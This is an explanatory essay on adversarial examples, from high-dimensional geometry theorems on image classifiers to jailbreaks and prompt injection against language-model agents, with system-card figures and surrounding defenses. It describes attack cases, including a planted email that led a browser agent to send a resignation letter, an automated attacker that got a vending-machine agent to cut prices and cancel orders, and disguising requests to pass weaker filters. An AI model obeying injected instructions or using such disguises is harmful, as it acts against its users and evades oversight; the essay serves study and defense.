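Certified defenses show that a model can resist small changes to many images. Some theorists have argued that no model could do so for nearly all images, because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. An image with n pixel values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. When n is large, almost every point in the cube is very close to any region that fills at least half of the cube, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. If a classifier assigns less than half the cube to "cat", the rest of the cube is therefore close to nearly all the points labeled "cat".

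Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it with a misprint corrected. Take a random image from one class, and suppose that the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class. The probability that the classifier gets the image wrong, or that an adversarial example lies within distance r of it, is at least

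1 − U · exp(−πr²) / (2πr)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If ten classes each fill their own tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10. At r = 1, at least 93% of images are then misclassified or vulnerable. For comparison, two random points in the cube for CIFAR-10 images are typically about 23 apart. The theorem covers every possible classifier, even a perfect one, so under its assumptions it strongly favors the attacker.

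The weak point is U, because real photographs of cats fill much less than a tenth of the cube. Almost every point in it is static. If a class occupies a tiny region, its density there must be very high, and the formula can give a value below zero, which rules nothing out. Pal, Sulam and Vidal, in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* (2023), proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. This favors the defender but doesn't explain how to find the classifier.

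Goradel and colleagues checked whether real images meet the first condition. They drew the smallest box they could around each class in three collections of images and measured its volume. For 32-by-32-pixel pictures of vegetable seeds, their average figure implies a box with about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. With a density that high, the formula rules nothing out until r reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random points. The boxes are rough estimates, because the researchers had only 300 original seed images per class and made the rest by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering them. But the estimates seem very unlikely to be wrong by enough to make the theorem useful for these images.

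Attacks still needed smaller changes per pixel as images got larger. Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on the same pictures at several sizes and measured the change needed to fool each classifier on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained network on the seed pictures, the change fell from about 4 levels per pixel value at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.7 levels at 400 by 400. The total Euclidean distance rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Whether larger images are more vulnerable therefore depends on the measure, although the change per pixel is closer to what a person would notice. They left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks.

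*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) provides some evidence that the design of networks makes them vulnerable. Daniely and Mehalel proved that one gradient step is usually enough to change the output of a two-class convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an entire image. For an input x with d values and Euclidean length ‖x‖, the step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about a fiftieth of the input's length, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how much wider each layer can be than the one before, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Most importantly, it assumes random weights, as in a network before training. The result therefore favors the attacker only against untrained networks, and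 training might remove the weakness or make it worse.

### How much of the input space a model claims

Another approach is to measure which images a trained network accepts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random static and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. One of their two measures is the participation ratio,

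d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction i. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images assigned to a class spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Natural images of a class spanned about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by the other measure. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy fell as the dimension rose. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, and most of the images they accepted with confidence looked like noise. The search produced a recognizable dog, horse or deer only for a few classes with the lowest dimensions.

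This clarifies what Goodfellow and Papernot meant when they wrote that a model has to produce good outputs for every possible input. A standard network confidently classifies static as cats almost anywhere in the cube, and a defender would have to eliminate nearly all of these errors while ensuring that the network still recognizes real cats.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because a high-dimensional set extends in almost every direction and so comes close to every image. They support this with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. As its dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, while a norm ball of 8 levels reaches only 1.7 from its center. The toy model is therefore consistent with their argument that higher dimension brings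 the set closer, but it doesn't explain why such small changes work.

The correlation doesn't establish the cause either. If a network is easy to fool, the search only has to change the static slightly, so the images it finds keep most of the static's variety. The measured dimension may partly be a result of how easy the network is to fool, rather than the cause.

### Whether hard computation helps the defender

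Mathematical results on learning give a more mixed picture than cryptography, which seems to favor the defender. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) proved what the post called a first no free lunch theorem for adversarial examples. Suppose a developer chooses a model from some family, and the best one has an average error, or loss, of ℓ on ordinary inputs. An attacker is present with probability q and can choose inputs on which even the family's best model for those inputs has a loss of ℓ + α. Every model in the family then has an expected loss of at least ℓ + qα. For example, if ℓ = 0.05, q = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the expected loss is at least 0.11.

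This favors the attacker, but mostly because the theorem assumes that such an attack exists. A second theorem favors the defender. If the developer switches to a richer family of models that lowers the best achievable loss by β on any set of inputs, some model has an expected loss below ℓ + qα − β. The benefit disappears if the attacker finds an equally effective attack on the richer family, and complex models need more data. Papernot and colleagues attributed the conflict between accuracy and robustness to this need for data, since a developer with a fixed amount can't keep making the model more complex. They saw no conflict in principle, because nobody can fool a classifier that is right about every input.

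These theorems do not account for computing time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018), proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, given unlimited time. They then constructed a task on which a simple method quickly learns an accurate classifier and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm that uses training data only through estimated averages can find the robust one. Many standard methods use data in this way. The result favors the attacker on the constructed task, but it does not show whether recognizing photographs is similar.

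In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), Głuch, Turan and colleagues studied attackers and defenders who both have limited computing power. They proved that almost every classification task allows at least one of three things: a defense, a watermark that lets a model's owner recognize copies of it, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack here is an efficient way to produce inputs that look ordinary and fool every efficient defender. They built an example of one with fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data. A defense always exists for tasks that are simple enough by a standard measure of complexity. So the answer to the post's theoretical question may differ from task to task.

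Ball, Gluch and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), studied filters that check prompts before a language model reads them. They proved, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that some language models have no efficient prompt filter that works. An attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the model can recover it, but a filter with less computing power can't distinguish it from a harmless prompt. This favors the attacker when the filter is weaker than the model, which developers usually prefer because it costs less. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any particular product is one of them.

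Cryptography uses hard computational problems to protect whoever is hiding a message. This is ordinarily the defender, but when an attacker hides a message from a prompt filter, the same mathematics protects the attacker.

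## Language models and other systems in use

On February 24, 2017, nine days after the cleverhans post, OpenAI published its own version, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, with four more authors, Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark. People who study AI safety usually think about harder questions, such as how to control systems much more intelligent than humans. Goodfellow, Papernot and their co-authors called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term, because simple algorithms already behave in ways their designers did not intend. One of their cases was a program that plays the video game Pong. An attacker could make the program move its paddle down when it should go up by changing the screen too subtly for a person to notice.

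Machine learning's vulnerability to adversarial attacks has lasted beyond the short term and has since appeared in language models. OpenAI has called one form of it "a hard, open problem" because the field has struggled with such attacks for so long.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its user's intent. This is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can act, for example by sending email or buying things. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from tests of the agent in the company's web browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply,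 but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox, followed its instructions, and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both fit the definition of an adversarial example. As in the panda example, the attacker can leave the model's parameters alone and change only its input. But unlike the label "gibbon", which is wrong only because the picture shows a panda, bomb instructions are wrong whatever the prompt was. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party who may never have interacted with the system directly.

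### Why the defender's task grew

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. Image researchers could confine the attacker to a norm ball, which limits how much a picture can change, because they wanted the altered picture to keep its original label. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original, so the attacker can write anything, at any length and over several messages. Anyone who has the model's weights can also retrain it.

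The post's point about the number of possible inputs applies even more strongly to language models. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts just 1,500 tokens (about two pages) long, which is more than the number of possible CIFAR-10 images.

Harm also has no formal definition. A researcher can count misclassified images, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, and researchers usually use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many automated judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. A defense that contains a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge fails. People without expert knowledge are poor judges too, since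 they can't tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a researcher can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. But a realistic test needs lifelike tools and accounts, which take a lot of work to build.

The third difficulty is finding the worst attacks. An attacker on an image classifier can follow the gradient, making small changes to pixels, but text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed slightly. Rando and colleagues describe automated searches over text as close to random, and say that the best attacks often come from human experts. Expert attackers are scarce, which helps defenders a little, but defenders also need strong attacks to train against and to learn whether a defense passed a test because it is robust or because the test was weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr,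 Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses, most of which had first been reported as nearly unbreakable. The attacks broke all twelve, most of them with success rates above 90%.

Rando and colleagues also discuss views opposed to their own. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy games to real security. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than altered images, because a classifier must still recognize guacamole in an image, while a language model can simply never explain how to make explosives. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so "never" is difficult to define and to check.

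They accept that newer models are probably harder to attack, but think the improvement is mostly in the average case. Most models still produce harmful output under a good enough attack, and rare successes matter more as models become more capable. This is a fair reply to the claim that the problem is solved, but less convincing as evidence that there has been no progress, because an attack that takes a month of expert work is a smaller threat than one anyone can copy from a website.

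### How current models fare

The strongest evidence of progress comes from developers, who now build their own attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to find prompt injections while other models were trained to resist it. In a copy of an earlier contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the GPT-5.1 model in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The best attacks on language models no longer have to come from people, at least for a company with enough computing power to search for them. OpenAI spent about as much computation on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this type, and it does not share the model.

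OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This is adversarial training applied to text. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI calls an attack a direct injection when the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection arrives in a webpage, file or email.

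| Test | Attacks that succeed on GPT-5.6 Sol | On GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect injection, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect injection, at least one success in 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | 27.0% | 8.5% |

On the second test, an attacker would need about 27 attempts per success against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 480 against Astra, a large increase for a model only one generation newer. An attacker who can send a lot of email could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000.

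The test designs also favor the defender. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it, although the test scenarios were new. For the third row, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks collected in contests earlier in 2026. The people who wrote those attacks could not have studied Astra, so the attacker moved first in that test.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests deal with this problem better. In one, half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. In another, attackers also new to the model conversed with it and adapted their approach to its answers. The model passed a given number of attempts only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, without the separate classifiers that protect the deployed product.

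OpenAI also found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 after training it against GPT-Red. Image classifiers have generally become less accurate on unaltered images as they became more robust, so if OpenAI's result is confirmed, language models avoid one of the main drawbacks of adversarial training.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It set itself the goal of making attacks more difficult and expensive.

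The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a similar view the same month. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with an old attack on websites, in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark some text as data and train the model to ignore instructions there, but the model may still follow them. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that language models may be unsuitable for tasks where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

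This is an expert's judgment about current designs, not a proof. An attacker's advantage can also end, as it did with database attacks. Those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery. They are now rare on websites because programmers adopted a design that rules them out, but nobody has found an equivalent design for language models.

OpenAI and the NCSC differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI puts much of its effort into making models harder to fool, while the NCSC tells organizations to assume that an attacker will fool the model. In interim guidance from August 2026, the NCSC advised organizations not to rely on a model's built-in safety features and to first decide how much an agent needs to do without human approval (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) lists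 the main controls as human oversight, tight limits on access, and sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment).

### Defenses around the model

In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot asked whether a model could give good outputs for every possible input. As the NCSC's advice suggests, this leaves out the larger system through which people usually use a language model. That system can prevent harm even when the model makes a mistake.

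One option is to screen the model's inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, provides independent evidence that this helps. SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's next flagship model before its release in November. In one test, it asked for help with evading biological screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, but every version with the full set of safeguards refused every time. The classifiers evidently blocked requests that the model's own training had failed to make it refuse. However, the test used a fixed set of requests, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would work against someone who adapts to them.

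Screening also has drawbacks. A strict filter blocks legitimate work, such as a biologist's questions about a virus, and a filter with much less computing power than the model may be unable to recognize a disguised request, as the theorem by Ball and colleagues implies. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Rando and colleagues add that outsiders find it hard to test a system with many layers they cannot see, so only attackers may know its weaknesses.

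A developer can also limit what an agent can do, whatever it reads. David C recommends this most strongly, and cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major works on it. Their system, CaMeL, fixes the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so text in an email can't add a new step. Ordinary code enforces the limits, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment. This is the closest language models have come to the separation that protects databases. The email could still mislead the agent within the permitted steps, for example by making it write a false summary.

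Such limits make agents less useful. David C also mentions a rule from a discussion on social media that an agent reading a stranger's message should have only the permissions the stranger would have. An assistant that followed this rule could not read a customer's email and then look up the order in a private database. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

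OpenAI uses a milder version, in which the agent must ask the user before taking consequential actions such as purchases. In tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, this policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The policy consists of instructions to the model, so it gives less protection than a limit enforced by code.

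Developers who keep updating a model can also patch it after each attack appears, which changes the order of moves. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reduced that rate to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In SecureBio's case, OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release, and that version refused every request on the task even without the classifiers.

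Patching works best when the developer finds the attack first. OpenAI has an advantage in this search that is not discussed in the 2017 post, because its automated attacker can read the model's private reasoning and outside attackers can't. But each patch deals only with attacks that somebody has found, so developers are still fixing some vulnerabilities while others remain open, though they now do it faster. Frequent, unannounced updates also make it hard for independent researchers to repeat a test or tell whether a defense has improved.

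Finally, a company can restrict or ban the accounts of people who keep attempting attacks. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Attackers then risk losing access each time they fail, which matters because most attacks take many attempts, but legitimate researchers flagged by mistake lose access too. These restrictions do little against prompt injection, because the attacker can put the instructions on a webpage without opening an account. Detailed logs are more useful there, because David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, and a series of failed actions by an agent may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

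All of these defenses depend on the developer controlling the system. If a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can run a private copy with no filter, monitoring or account, and can keep using the old version after the developer releases a fix. The only defense left is the model's training, and the attacker can retrain the model.

### Whether laboratory attacks are realistic

A different objection is that researchers have been studying the wrong attacks. Goodfellow raised it himself when he called norm balls a toy game. He also co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) with Gilmer and colleagues, which argued that real attackers seldom have to keep to tiny changes. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or take a new one. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), by Apruzzese and colleagues, argued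 that people who attack working systems generally use simpler and cheaper methods than those in the research literature.

If attacks are rare, a defense can also cause more errors than it prevents. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, made an ImageNet classifier more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. Goodfellow calculated in 2018 that it was worthwhile only if adversarial examples made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. The real threshold is probably higher, since Engstrom and colleagues later found the defense much weaker than its designers had reported. Few photo services are likely to face attacks at that rate, so leaving a classifier undefended may often be sensible.

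This objection weakens the case that altered images are an urgent threat, but it weakens the post's argument about why defense is hard much less. Goodfellow and Papernot based that argument on the full range of possible inputs. An attacker who ignores the norm ball has more options than one who stays inside it, and a defense that fails inside the ball also fails against the stronger attacker. The objection does mean that a high score in the norm-ball game is little evidence of safety in use.

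Attacks in tests look much more like real attacks when the target is a language model, because the attacker needs only to write text. OpenAI has shown that a laboratory attack can carry over to a working system. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

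Test results still can't show how often real attacks succeed. As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages are the share of attempts that worked in its tests, not the probability of a breach. That probability also depends on how many people attack a system, how skilled they are, and what they stand to gain.
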